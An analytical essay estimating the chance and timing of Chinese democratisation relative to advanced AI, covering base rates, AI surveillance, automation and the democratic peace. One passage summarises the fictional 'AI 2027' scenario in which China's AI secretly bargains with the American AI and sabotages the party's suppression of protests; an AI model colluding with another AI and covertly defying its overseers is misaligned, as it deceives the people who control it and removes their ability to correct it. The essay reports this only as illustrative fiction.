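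Comparing countries by income makes democracy in China look more likely. Treisman notes that only three kinds of country have ever passed about $25,000 a head: democracies, dictatorships with enormous oil revenues, and Singapore. China was still below $15,000 in 2016, a level at which autocracy is common. If its income has since grown by an illustrative 5% a year, it is now close to $25,000. But Singapore is the only non-democracy to have passed that level without enormous oil revenues, and one case is not enough to calculate a rate of democratisation. Singapore is also a city-state whose ruling party holds real, if lopsided, elections, and its system has not changed. Countries that democratised before reaching $25,000 are missing from this group.

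Economic development might affect politics through education, urban work and a middle class that wants its property protected. The CCP can interfere with some of these. If the party writes the textbooks, for example, more schooling won't necessarily make citizens more liberal. Treisman cites a study by Davide Cantoni and colleagues, who found that a new Chinese school curriculum made students more sceptical of unconstrained democracy.

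### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan is the most hopeful precedent. The Kuomintang modelled its organisation on the Soviet Communist Party, as the CCP did, and governed Taiwan under martial law for 38 years. The island's income nearly quadrupled under Chiang Kai-shek, who died in 1975, yet in the following decade Taiwan moved by only one point on the 21-point Polity scale of democracy. But in 1986 Chiang's son and successor, Chiang Ching-kuo, let an illegal opposition party stand, and he lifted martial law the next year. Voters elected a full legislature in 1992 and a president in 1996.

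The Kuomintang won both elections and did not lose the presidency until 2000. This may be the most important fact about Taiwan for thinking about China, because it shows that a ruling party can give up its monopoly on power and still hold office for years. Leaders also have a personal interest in a transition to democracy. According to Geddes and colleagues, 80% of leaders who lost power when a party regime fell escaped exile, prison and death if democracy followed, compared with 36% if another autocracy did.

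South Korea's transition was more violent. Income more than tripled under General Park Chung-hee, whose intelligence chief shot him dead in 1979. Another general, Chun Doo-hwan, then seized power, and his troops killed many protesters in Gwangju in 1980. The government did not concede a direct presidential election until June 1987, after weeks of huge demonstrations. The opposition split its vote, and Chun's chosen successor, Roh Tae-woo, won.

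Neither Taiwan nor South Korea is a close match for China. Both relied on American protection, which gave the United States influence it has never had in Beijing. Taiwan had held local elections since the 1950s, so its opposition politicians had experience and followers. The military ruled South Korea, and military regimes give up power more readily than ruling parties do. The CCP has also seen what happened in Taiwan, and has refused since 1989 to bargain with organised opponents. Still, democratisation looked unlikely in both places a few years before it happened, and it came about a decade after the death of the ruler who had presided over the economic boom.

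### When the leader goes

Treisman thinks this sequence is common. He compared periods just after an autocracy had replaced its leader with periods in which the same leader stayed. Richer countries and those with more schooling moved further towards democracy after a replacement, but income made almost no difference while the leader stayed. Economic growth helps a ruler survive, since it pleases citizens and pays for the police, but it also changes the society his successor will govern.

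He lists 13 autocrats under whom income per person rose by at least 150%. In the ten years after they left, their countries gained an average of 8.5 points on the Polity scale, compared with 1 point for autocracies in general. Spain, Portugal, South Korea and Indonesia made large gains, as did communist Bulgaria and Mongolia. The scores of Libya, Singapore and China after Deng Xiaoping did not change.

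*Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover* (Treisman 2015) attributes much of the pattern to selection. Reformers in autocracies tend either to democratise or to lose power early, so long-serving autocrats are rarely reformers. Treisman's later review reports that even a leader's natural death can make democratisation possible, because what matters is the arrival of a new leader.

Xi fits the theory's description of a long-serving ruler who will not reform, which implies that the chance of democracy is very low while he stays and higher for some years after he goes. But most changes of autocratic leader do not lead to democracy. Of the 1,126 in Treisman's data, which go back to 1875 and exclude natural deaths, 84 (about 7%) were transitions to democracy. The corresponding figure from Geddes and her colleagues, for the period since 1945, is below 25%. China has changed leaders several times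 since Mao died in 1976 without becoming a democracy, but it was much poorer then, and the next succession will be the first since it became a country of middling wealth.

A future Chinese leader could bring about democracy by mistake, as many rulers probably have. *Democracy by mistake* (Treisman, 2020) examined every democratisation from 1800 to 2015. Depending on the measure of democracy, theories that rulers deliberately chose to share power fitted 22% to 39% of cases. In 67% to 85%, the rulers had probably made at least one mistake that weakened their hold on power, meaning that they passed over an available course with better prospects. Some held a vote that they expected to win, as Augusto Pinochet did in Chile. Others made concessions and lost control of the results, as Gorbachev did. In Spain, Franco's heirs picked a prime minister, Adolfo Suárez, whom they trusted to preserve the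 system, but he dismantled it.

Treisman studied only cases in which democracy arrived, so his figures do not show how often a ruler's mistake leads to democracy. Many mistakes do not. The Great Leap Forward, for example, killed tens of millions of people without weakening the CCP's hold on power. Hindsight also makes a fallen ruler's choices look worse than they did at the time. The finding is more useful as a warning against assuming that the CCP will never democratise because its leaders do not want to, since most of the rulers who lost power to democracy did not want to democratise either.

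The CCP has guarded against Gorbachev's mistake more carefully than any other party, but it is less clear that it has guarded against Leopoldo Galtieri's. Galtieri, Argentina's military ruler, started a war over the Falkland Islands in 1982, lost it, and lost power as a result. A failed attack on Taiwan could bring democracy to China in the same way, but too late to prevent the war.

### From yearly rates to dates

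If the annual hazard is *h*, the chance that China democratises within *t* years is P = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*. Here 1 − *h* is the chance that China does not democratise in a given year, and (1 − *h*)^*t* is the chance that it does not democratise in any of the *t* years. Counting from 2026, *t* is 9 for 2035, 24 for 2050 and 74 for 2100.

| Basis for the estimate | Annual hazard | By 2035 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
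|---|---|---|---|---|
| All autocracies | 2.5% | 20% | 46% | 85% |
| Party regimes, with the post-1990 odds of democracy | about 2% | 17% | 38% | 78% |
| Round middle figure | 1% | 9% | 21% | 52% |
| Revolutionary regimes | 0.65% | 6% | 14% | 38% |

Narrowing the comparison to governments more like China's lowers the estimated chance of a democratic transition by 2050 from nearly one in two to about one in seven. Revolutionary regimes resemble China's most, so they deserve the most weight even though there are few of them. China's wealth, the CCP's age and an approaching succession are reasons for a somewhat higher estimate, but the party's record of repression and its study of other parties' failures are reasons not to raise it much. A sensible middle estimate is about a 1% chance of transition each year, though anything from 0.5% to 2% is hard to rule out.

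A constant hazard is a simplification because it gives a year of firm control under Xi the same chance of democratisation as the year after his death. A more realistic pattern, though still an invented one, would be a hazard of 0.3% a year while he rules, 4% in each of the five years after he leaves, and 1% a year after that. The chance of democratisation over those five years is about 18%, which is within the range that past leadership changes suggest. If Xi leaves in 2032, aged 79, the chance of democratisation is 13% by 2035 and 30% by 2050. If he stays until 2037, the chance is 3% by 2035 and 27% by 2050. The date of his departure hardly matters over a few decades, but it matters more than almost anything else in the calculation over the next decade, when AI may be changing fastest.

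### The forecasters' numbers against the record

The 67% chance of democracy by 2100 that Metaculus users gave China equals an average of nearly 1.5% a year, and the 75% chance of a break in CCP rule equals about 1.8% a year. Both rates fall between those for revolutionary regimes and those for party regimes in general, so both are consistent with history.

The implied share of losses of power that end in democracy, nearly nine in ten, fits the historical record less well, since the share there is two in three at best. Allowing for a second chance at democracy closes part of the gap. Suppose the CCP falls in 2060, democracy follows at once with a chance of two in three, and otherwise a new autocracy has the average hazard of 2.5% a year. The total chance of democracy by 2100 would then be about 88%. If the party fell in 2090, there would be little time for a second attempt, and the chance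 would be much closer to two in three. The CCP might also win the first free elections, as the Kuomintang did, in which case China would become a democracy without the party losing power.

The ratio is fragile because it relies on so few forecasters. At one end of the middle half of the Metaculus forecasts on party control, 73% of losses of power would have to lead to democracy. At the other end, democracy would be more likely than the party losing power.

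### Whether a Chinese democracy would last

All these figures count a democratisation even if a coup reverses it a year later. China's income would probably help a new democracy survive, though researchers who doubt that wealth brings about democracy disagree on whether it helps democracy last. Przeworski and his co-authors found that income protects existing democracies, while Acemoglu and his colleagues found no effect on their survival once they allowed for countries' different histories. Treisman estimates that a democracy's chance of surviving twenty years rises from about zero at an income of $2,000 per person to near certainty at $10,000, which China has passed. South Korea, for example, held free elections in 1960, when it was poor, but lost its democracy to Park's coup the next year. The democracy it established in 1987, when it was richer, has lasted.

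However, the certainty comes from fitting a straight line to the data, and countries do not follow it exactly. Argentina kept switching between elected and authoritarian governments until its income per person approached $13,000. Thailand appears on Treisman's list of democratisations seven times. The precedents among great powers are worse, since Germany's first democracy lasted 14 years and Russia's not much longer.

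Suppose that China had a 1% chance of democratising in each year that it was not a democracy, and that a Chinese democracy had a 2% chance of failing each year, again an invented figure. The chance of China democratising at least once by 2050 would still be 21%, but the chance of it being a democracy in 2050 would be 17%. In many of those cases, the democracy would be only a few years old.

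## Whether AI will come first and strengthen one-party rule

These base rates come from governments that rose or fell before advanced AI existed. If advanced AI arrives before China democratises, a yearly chance of about 1% may no longer apply, because AI could change how firmly the party controls the country. The order also matters because a democratic government in Beijing can make an AI race safer only if it takes office while the race is still going on.

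### When advanced AI might arrive

Most forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI with broadly human abilities. Their dates differ partly because forecasters define AGI differently.

Demis Hassabis, who founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, in 2028 or 2029, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One demanding test he has proposed is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

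Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, starts with a lower threshold, "minimal AGI", which can do the mental tasks that most people typically do. "Full AGI" can also achieve exceptional feats such as devising new scientific theories. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports his estimate of even odds for minimal AGI by 2028, with full AGI three to six years later.

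A large panel gives much later dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from AI specialists and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, is on sale, and costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median date was 2050, with a one in four chance by 2039 and a three in four chance by 2065.

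The last column of this table applies the middle estimate of 1% a year to each date.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Chance that China democratises by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, minimal AGI | Typical mental tasks of most people | By 2028 (even odds) | About 2% |
| Hassabis | Full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | 2% to 3% |
| Legg, full AGI | Exceptional achievements as well | 2031 to 2034, if minimal AGI comes in 2028 | 5% to 8% |
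| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median, if this century) | 21% |

The panel's date is probably too late for judging military rivalry. A secret, expensive military system that excelled at cyberattack and war planning could alarm a rival years before any system was cheap, on sale and better than most professionals at everything.

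Recent experience also favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had expected much slower progress than occurred, experts somewhat slower, and company leaders slightly faster. For example, the panel's experts predicted in April and May 2026 that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed four times out of five on software tasks that take a human expert about 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a model had reached 3.1 hours. Still, accuracy over 18 months is weak evidence for a forecast of AGI, and Hassabis and Legg work for a company that profits from high expectations. A range from 2028 to the 2040s for AGI seems reasonable, which puts the chance that Chinese democracy comes first between one in fifty and one in five.

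### Why a late democracy would not help

Democratisation can reduce the risk of war only in the years after it happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI race brings a 2% risk of war in each of the next ten years, and that a democratic China would halve that risk. The risk over the decade is about 18.3% if China stays as it is and 9.6% if it becomes a democracy at the start. But if the chance of democratisation is 1% each year, China would on average spend only about 5% of the decade as a democracy, and the expected risk would fall only to about 17.9%. Democratisation in 2045 would come too late to change the decade's risk.

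A later democracy might still matter in two ways. First, if American leaders believed that China would soon be democratic, they might be less tempted to attack before it gained advanced AI, though a 1% yearly chance is too small to give them much reason to wait. Second, the dangerous period might last for decades if AI spreads gradually and neither country gains a decisive advantage. Forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel give this some support. The panel thought AI's impact by 2040 was most likely to resemble that of electricity, with a 35% chance, but gave another 35% to something larger, on the scale of agriculture or the rise of humans.

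### Surveillance that stops protest early

The most direct evidence that AI strengthens the party comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The four economists counted 9,267 episodes of political unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, using a database that extracts events from news reports. They then searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found about 28,000 in which the police and other security bodies bought from facial-recognition companies.

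The economists first tested whether unrest leads police to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), the prefecture's security purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Because some other local change might have caused both, the economists repeated the analysis using only the unrest predicted by local weather on days with unrest elsewhere in China. Thunder and rain affect whether people gather but have no obvious direct effect on police contracts. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

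Measuring whether the technology works is harder, because the police buy most of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues instead compared how prefectures responded to weather that usually favours unrest. Where the stock of police AI was one standard deviation larger, the effect of such weather was about a quarter smaller. A similar increase in the combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras halved the effect. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, and neither did AI bought by bodies such as hospitals, schools and public banks, which suggests the result does not simply reflect better-run cities.

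This is careful work, but the main estimate is not very precise. In two of the four versions of the model, the reduction of a quarter is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Only about a quarter of the episodes were protests, and the rest were public demands or threats, such as a threat to boycott. The results for protests alone were similar. The economists do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

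They also found that repression helps Chinese AI companies. In the two years after a company won its first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products, an increase of nearly 49%. Some of these were for commercial customers, and the company became three times as likely to start exporting. The party therefore has reason to keep buying, both because the technology helps it keep order and because the purchases support an industry it needs in its rivalry with the United States.

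The study ends before the arrival of large language models, which can read and write as well as recognise faces. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Party's AI* (2025) describes how the CCP uses these models to automate censorship and to suppress dissent before it spreads. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent for a system that alerts the police as soon as an incident begins to develop, then reviews footage of any incidents it missed in order to improve. Other Chinese institutions have proposed combining street cameras, noise sensors, social media posts and reports from social services. Hong Kong's government plans an AI "City Brain", according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026).

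Patents and plans show what officials want from AI, but they are not evidence that it works. Zhang (2026), in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*, found companies at a Beijing police equipment fair promoting cameras that supposedly measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation". Official claims are no more reliable. *AI-empowered safety* (2026), an article in the state-run Beijing Review, names AI as a main reason for China's growing safety and cites a 12.8% fall in criminal cases in 2025, but that national total doesn't show how much of the fall was due to AI rather than to other changes that year.

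Even if the newer tools work better than facial recognition did, stopping local protests would not necessarily keep a regime from falling, because elite splits and coups also bring down autocracies, and street cameras do little against either. If, for illustration, a third of China's 1% yearly chance of democratisation depended on mass protest and AI halved that third, the total would fall to about 0.83%.

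### Machines in place of soldiers and police

An autocrat facing a huge crowd needs people who will obey an order to shoot. Pei listed an uprising that the army refused to crush among the ways the CCP might fall. Armed robots and drones would remove that danger if they could control a city without the consent of thousands of young conscripts and officers.

No AI system so far comes close to replacing the troops who cleared Beijing's streets in 1989, though some do save labour. Beraja and colleagues found that local police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. Shenzhen has put a robot on traffic duty.

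Iran's AI surveillance did not prevent an uprising, and the government needed armed men to put it down. It had installed cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, yet millions of people joined protests in January 2026. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) attributes the regime's survival to live ammunition and foreign militias, and reports that the death toll may have passed thirty thousand. A ruler with reliable armed machines would have less need for troops, local or foreign.

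Such machines would also create a new danger for the ruler. A handful of disloyal people among those who write the software, maintain the weapons and hold the passwords could do what once took several army divisions. Xi has already purged most of his high command, so he clearly worries about the loyalty of people close to him. With automation, he would depend on fewer people but have to trust each of them more. That makes a popular revolution less likely to succeed but may make a palace coup easier, and coups rarely lead to democracy.

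### Automation and the power to strike

Workers can threaten a government because it needs what they produce. Polish shipyard workers used that power in 1980 to win an independent trade union from a communist party. If AI and robots did most of the work, a strike would hurt the state much less, and the state could fund itself from the income machines generate instead of taxing wages.

The closest comparison is with oil states, where governments get rich without depending on the skills or cooperation of their citizens. A heavily automated China might become rich in the same way. Its income would then be a poor guide to its chances of democracy, and the argument that prosperity will eventually reduce the party's control would be much weaker.

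In the shorter term, however, automation could hurt the party by putting people out of work. The government seems to take this risk seriously. In October 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments to be prudent about how widely and quickly labour-intensive industries adopt AI. Farquharson (2026) writes in *China's AI Jobs Problem* that officials had not asked so clearly for slower adoption before, but that policy still strongly favours spreading the technology. Laid-off workers can't strike, but they can still protest. The risk to the party may therefore rise during the years of disruption and fall afterwards, if the party can afford to support the people whose labour it no longer needs.

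### How AI could mislead the party

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in the essay *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI could make autocrats worse informed. Elections, courts and a critical press can expose a democratic government's mistakes. An autocrat who silences critics and trains AI on the information that remains may get his own assumptions back, presented as objective analysis.

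Anastasopoulos and Lian make a related argument about prediction. Any system that labels people as risky needs a cut-off. A low cut-off flags many innocent people, who become resentful, while a high one misses real opponents. The problem is worse because active dissidents are rare. Suppose ten people in a million are a real threat and a system classifies 99% of people correctly. It will find nearly all of the ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police must then ignore most alerts or harass about a thousand harmless citizens for every real opponent.

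Their main Chinese example is the health code of the zero-covid years, which gave each person a colour that decided whether they could travel or enter public places. In 2022, officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. Abuses like this helped discredit the system. That November, people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against the controls, and within weeks the government had abandoned most of them. The leaders had either not learned of the discontent from their surveillance in time or not acted on what they learned.

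Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far in claiming that better AI cannot overcome this problem. At 99.99% accuracy, the same system would flag only about 100 innocent people, and a second system could check those. The party can also wait until a few people gather and then identify them, rather than predict who will become a dissident. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is already good at identifying people who gather. The party also remained in power after the zero-covid protests, and the police detained some of the protesters.

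Distorted information is a more lasting weakness. Officials hide bad news when their superiors demand stability and exaggerate threats when they demand vigilance, and better software cannot recover information that nobody recorded. The party hopes that AI will let it bypass some of these officials. *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (Mei and Rinaldi, 2026), written for the American think tank RAND, describes AI as a way for Beijing to see more of what its fragmented security bureaucracy is doing without reorganising it. It also warns that the effort may create new vulnerabilities.

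Fear of surveillance adds to the problem, because people who think a machine is always watching hide their discontent from the government and from each other. In Nathan's account, regimes fall like bank runs, so this fear makes each person slower to join a protest but leaves more hidden anger to spread once enough people do. AI might therefore make uprisings rarer and more sudden. A misinformed ruler can also fail in ways unrelated to democracy, such as by starting a war he wrongly expects to win.

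Citizens gain tools too. Protesters in Hong Kong used masks, umbrellas and laser pointers against cameras, and AI can help people translate forbidden news or write software that gets around censorship. But the government owns the cameras, controls the networks and can order companies to hand over data. Inter Press Service's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), an interview with the ASPI analyst Fergus Ryan, adds that the same kind of AI helps the state shape what people believe. Inside China, the state seems to have the advantage for now.

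### Democracy as a result of winning the race

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known case for using AI to spread democracy in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. As quoted in Corr (2025), *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, he saw "no strong reason" to expect AI to advance democracy and peace by itself, in the way he thought it would advance health, so democracies would have to bring that about.

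Under his plan, a coalition of democracies builds powerful AI first, partly by denying its rivals advanced chips and the machines that make them. The coalition uses its lead to gain military superiority and offers to share AI's benefits with countries that support it. As more countries join, the remaining autocracies become isolated until they too are better off accepting the offer and giving up the contest. Corr, who strongly supports the plan, would make Beijing's share conditional on ending its aggression towards Taiwan and other neighbours. AI would then help Chinese citizens get past censorship and build a movement for reform.

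In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark argued against the plan because nobody knows how to control AGI, so a coalition that raced to build it would endanger itself as well as its rivals. The plan is also politically difficult, because the CCP would see an offer that ends with uncensored information as a plan to remove it from power. The party has refused since 1989 to bargain with far weaker opponents, and it could not be sure that a coalition with overwhelming force would keep sharing the benefits. The plan therefore gives Beijing a reason to attack before the coalition's lead becomes decisive, which is the commitment problem again. Amodei's supporters can answer that a Chinese lead would be worse and that a large American lead might deter war, but the years before that lead is secure would still be dangerous.

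In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in 2025, AI helps to end one-party rule in China. The leading American project pauses to rebuild its AI in a safer form and keeps its lead. China's AI, which does not share its makers' aims, secretly strikes a bargain with the American one. Around 2030, large protests for democracy break out in China, and the party's AI sabotages the attempt to suppress them. After a bloodless coup assisted by drones, China holds elections.

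*AI 2027* is fiction meant to make possibilities concrete, and it offers no evidence about how likely they are. It does raise the possibility, which arguments about robot soldiers tend to miss, that the machines might not obey the party. The group behind it continues to revise its forecasts of AI progress, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier. Most importantly, in both Amodei's plan and *AI 2027*, China becomes democratic after the race has been decided, so democracy results from winning the race and cannot have made it less dangerous.

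### How far to move the estimate

Until advanced AI arrives, it makes sense to lower the yearly chance of democratisation slightly, from 1% to perhaps 0.8%. Surveillance already has a measurable effect on local unrest, while the case that AI might weaken the party rests more on argument and on a few episodes that the party survived. The lower rate reduces the chance of a democratic transition by 2035 from 9% to 7%, and by 2050 from 21% to about 17%. The size of the change is a judgement, and the evidence does not rule out keeping the estimate at 1%.

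A single rate makes less sense after advanced AI arrives. The yearly chance of democratisation could fall close to zero if the party controls obedient machines that can police the country and run the economy. It could rise well above 1% if AI brings mass unemployment, a lost war or machines that the party cannot control. If advanced AI arrives in 2035 and the rate then becomes either 0.2% or 1.8%, with equal probability, the average is still 1%. But the chance of democratisation over the following 65 years falls from 48% to 41%, because the higher rate in one case does not fully offset the lower rate in the other.

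The conclusion about timing is much firmer than the one about AI's effect on the party's strength. Even if AI doubled the yearly chance of democratisation to 2%, China would have only about a 6% chance of democratising by 2029, the later of Hassabis's dates, and 17% by 2035.

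## Why established democracies rarely fight each other

If China became a democracy while the race for advanced AI was still open, the main reason to expect less danger of war would be the democratic peace, the finding that democracies have almost never fought wars against each other. Chan (2009), in *The democratic peace proposition*, called it arguably the most popular subject in recent research on international relations. The finding is well supported, but it implies less than politicians tend to assume.

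### What the finding covers

The democratic peace is the finding that two democracies fight each other far less often than other pairs of states do. Researchers usually count a conflict as a war if at least 1,000 people die in battle, and then check whether both governments were democracies when it began.

By most counts, democracies go to war about as often as other states. The United States, Britain and France have all fought autocracies since 1945, and a democratic China might likewise still fight Vietnam, a one-party state. Researchers generally find that pairs of democracies are the most peaceful, followed by pairs of autocracies, and that mixed pairs, such as the United States and China today, have the most conflict.

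A few possible exceptions remain in dispute. In 1999 Pakistani troops crossed into the Kargil district of Indian-controlled Kashmir while both countries had elected governments, and the fighting killed roughly a thousand people. Whether this was a war between democracies depends partly on how much control Pakistan's prime minister had over his army, and people still argue about how much he knew of the plan. It could be similarly unclear whether a newly elected government in Beijing controlled the Chinese military.

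### How hard the pattern is to explain away

Researchers cannot assign governments to countries at random, so some hidden factor might make states both democratic and peaceful towards each other. In *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, Imai and Lo (2021) asked how strong such a factor would have to be to explain the peace between democracies.

The method comes from the old argument about whether smoking causes lung cancer. Suppose smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers, and a sceptic blames a gene that causes both the habit and the disease. If only carriers got lung cancer, the gene would have to be nine times as common among smokers to explain the difference, so if 5% of non-smokers carried it, 45% of smokers would have to. If some people without the gene also got lung cancer, the ratio would have to be even higher.

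Imai and Lo calculated that a hidden factor could explain away the link between democracy and peace only if it were 47 times more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs. By this measure, the link is at least five times as robust as the one between smoking and lung cancer.

Each observation is a pair of states in a given year, and there are 44,746 of them for 1990 to 1992 alone, or about 15,000 a year. The appendix to *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* repeats the test by decade. It compares how strong another factor would have to be to explain the peace between democracies with the strength of known factors, such as trade and financial openness. Only financial openness in the 1980s was strong enough to be a possible explanation, and only for disputes involving threats or uses of force, under one of two measures of democracy. Under the other measure,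 democracy had no visible link with deadly disputes in that decade.

The figure of 47 measures how hard it is to attribute the past pattern to a hidden cause. It does not mean that democracy in China would make war 47 times less likely. It also does not rule out that peace helps democracy survive, rather than democracy helping to keep the peace, or that the next few decades will differ from the last few.

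*The Democratic Peace*, by Dafoe, Oneal and Russett, found with corrected data and tests that pairs of democracies became more peaceful as the share of democracies in the world grew after 1816. The paper was testing a version of the idea that democracies stayed at peace with each other because they were a minority with common enemies, and it found the opposite of what that idea predicts. If the idea were right, a democratic China might weaken the peace among democracies by removing their largest rival.

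### Trade, borders and alliances

The political scientist Erik Gartzke argued in 2007 that capitalism explains the peace between democracies. In his account, rich countries gain more from trade than from conquering land, and open financial markets let governments show resolve without fighting, because a leader who accepts a fall in share prices shows he is serious. In his analysis of 1950 to 1992, democracy no longer had a clear effect on conflict once he allowed for development, financial openness and shared interests.

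If Gartzke is right, democratisation would do little to reduce the risk of conflict, since China has already grown rich and traded heavily with the United States under one-party rule. Export controls and separating the two economies would matter more than elections. But Imai and Lo's results make it unlikely that trade or finance fully explains the peace between democracies. Work by Michael Mousseau and Håvard Hegre suggests that this peace may hold only among economically advanced countries. If so, China's present income would help a Chinese democracy keep the peace.

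Douglas Gibler's explanation is more worrying for China. He argued that countries settle their borders first and become democratic afterwards. A country that fears losing territory keeps a large army and gives its leader wide powers, and it can limit both once its borders are secure. If he is right, democracies are at peace with each other because they have already settled the disputes most likely to cause wars.

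China has unsettled territorial disputes with India in the Himalayas, Japan in the East China Sea and several neighbours in the South China Sea, and it claims Taiwan. The United States has no border with China, but it has promised to defend Japan and the Philippines. An elected government in Beijing would inherit all these disputes. Gibler's theory is less convincing for distant pairs of democracies that never had a border to settle, but for China and its neighbours it is a serious reason to expect less than the average benefit from democratisation.

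Joanne Gowa and Henry Farber attribute the peace between democracies to the Cold War. Most democracies were then on the American side against the Soviet Union, so they had a strategic reason not to fight each other. Democracies still did not go to war with each other after the Soviet threat ended in 1991, which counts against this explanation. However, many of them remained American allies, and a democratic China would probably start outside that alliance system.

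India is a useful comparison because it was a democracy without an American alliance. During its 1971 war with Pakistan, President Nixon sent an aircraft carrier into the Bay of Bengal as a warning to India. The United States and India did not fight, but the fact that both were democracies did not prevent the naval threat.

### Shared norms

Researchers are more certain that established democracies rarely fight each other than they are about why. One explanation is that people in democracies are used to settling disputes by bargaining, voting and going to court, and expect other democracies to do the same. Each side can then make a concession without fearing that the other will treat it as weakness. Democracies expect autocracies to use force, and prepare to use it themselves.

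For the democratic peace to extend to China, its politicians would need years of practice in losing elections and leaving office, and its citizens would need to trust that courts applied the law to the powerful. Americans would also have to see China behaving like a democracy. Weart (2001), in *Remarks on the Ancient Evidence for Democratic Peace*, made this point about the Athenian invasion of Syracuse. Most of the evidence suggests that Syracuse was a democracy, but the majority in the Athenian assembly arguably did not see it behaving like one.

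Perception is probably important, but it makes the theory harder to test. If two democracies fight, a defender of the theory can always reply that one did not recognise the other as a democracy. Ido Oren has argued that Americans adjust their idea of democracy to fit their country's friendships, so a country starts to look less democratic to them once it becomes a rival. They could easily come to see a democratic China this way if it were competing for the lead in AI.

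Sebastian Rosato, a well-known critic of these mechanisms, pointed out in 2003 that the United States had worked to bring down elected governments during the Cold War, including those of Iran and Guatemala. He argued that American leaders would not have done this if they had felt bound to respect fellow democracies. Defenders answer that these were covert operations against fragile democracies rather than open wars. That distinction preserves the statistical finding that democracies rarely go to war with each other, but it offers little reassurance about AI, because an attack on a rival's data centres might also begin with covert sabotage.

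### Voters who punish leaders

Voters fund wars with their taxes and lose children in them, and they can remove a leader who starts a bad one. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues used this to explain why democracies rarely fight each other but do fight other states. A leader who needs millions of votes can't make up for a lost war by rewarding a few generals, so he avoids wars he might lose and commits heavy resources to those he fights. Another democracy would also fight hard, so it is a riskier target than a weak autocracy.

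Chinese voters could punish their government for losses in war only if elections could remove it and the news reported those losses honestly. After a deadly border clash with Indian troops in June 2020, the Chinese government waited eight months before announcing that four of its soldiers had died.

Rosato objected that autocrats also have reason to be careful, since a dictator who loses a war may face prison or death rather than retirement. Voters also tend to punish leaders late. *The Midterm Results Are Not a Clean Bill of Health* (Brechenmacher, 2026) lists the Iran war among the causes of the Republican defeat in the American elections of November 2026. The expectation of such a defeat did not prevent the war. Leaders would probably fear punishment more before a war with a nuclear power, but they would fear it less if they believed that AI would bring a quick victory with few casualties.

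### Debate that makes threats believable

Many wars begin because one side wrongly thinks the other is bluffing. James Fearon argued in 1994 that leaders who answer to the public lose support if they make a threat and then back down, since voters will think them weak or incompetent. These leaders therefore bluff less, and rivals have more reason to believe them. Kenneth Schultz added that an opposition party gains by exposing a foolish threat, so if it supports the government instead, a foreign rival learns that the threat is probably real.

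China would need an opposition that could criticise foreign policy without being jailed and that knew enough about military matters to judge a threat. The CCP already has a partial substitute in anti-foreign protests. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss has shown that it sometimes allows them to signal resolve, as it did after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and sometimes stops them to make compromise easier, as in 2001 after a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided. Democracy would make Beijing's signals clearer, but the government could no longer choose when to allow protests.

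Elected leaders lose some control because the public anger that makes their threats believable also makes those threats harder to withdraw. If two elected governments both promise to stand firm, both may mean it. Open debate therefore helps most when the danger comes from misjudging the other side's resolve. It helps much less with the commitment problem, in which each side judges the other accurately but fears what it will do once it is stronger.

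### Checks that slow the decision to fight

Leaders who have to persuade a cabinet, a legislature and the press to support a war need time, and the delay gives diplomats a chance to settle the dispute. If both governments are slow to start a war, each has less reason to fear a surprise attack.

Pei (2011), in *Peace, Democracy, and Nightmares in China*, made the fullest case that such checks would restrain Chinese foreign policy. He expected democracy to turn the PLA into a national army loyal to the state and harder for politicians to manipulate. He thought this change alone would make conflict with China's neighbours less likely.

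Pei also expected opposition parties and citizens' groups to make the government justify its security policy in public, by questioning military spending and pushing the armed forces to reveal more about their doctrine and capabilities. He thought a free press would also change the debate on issues such as Taiwan. Official coverage of Taiwan is so distorted, he argued, that ordinary people cannot understand the history of the dispute or the risks of a war. Open debate would let moderates answer the hawks.

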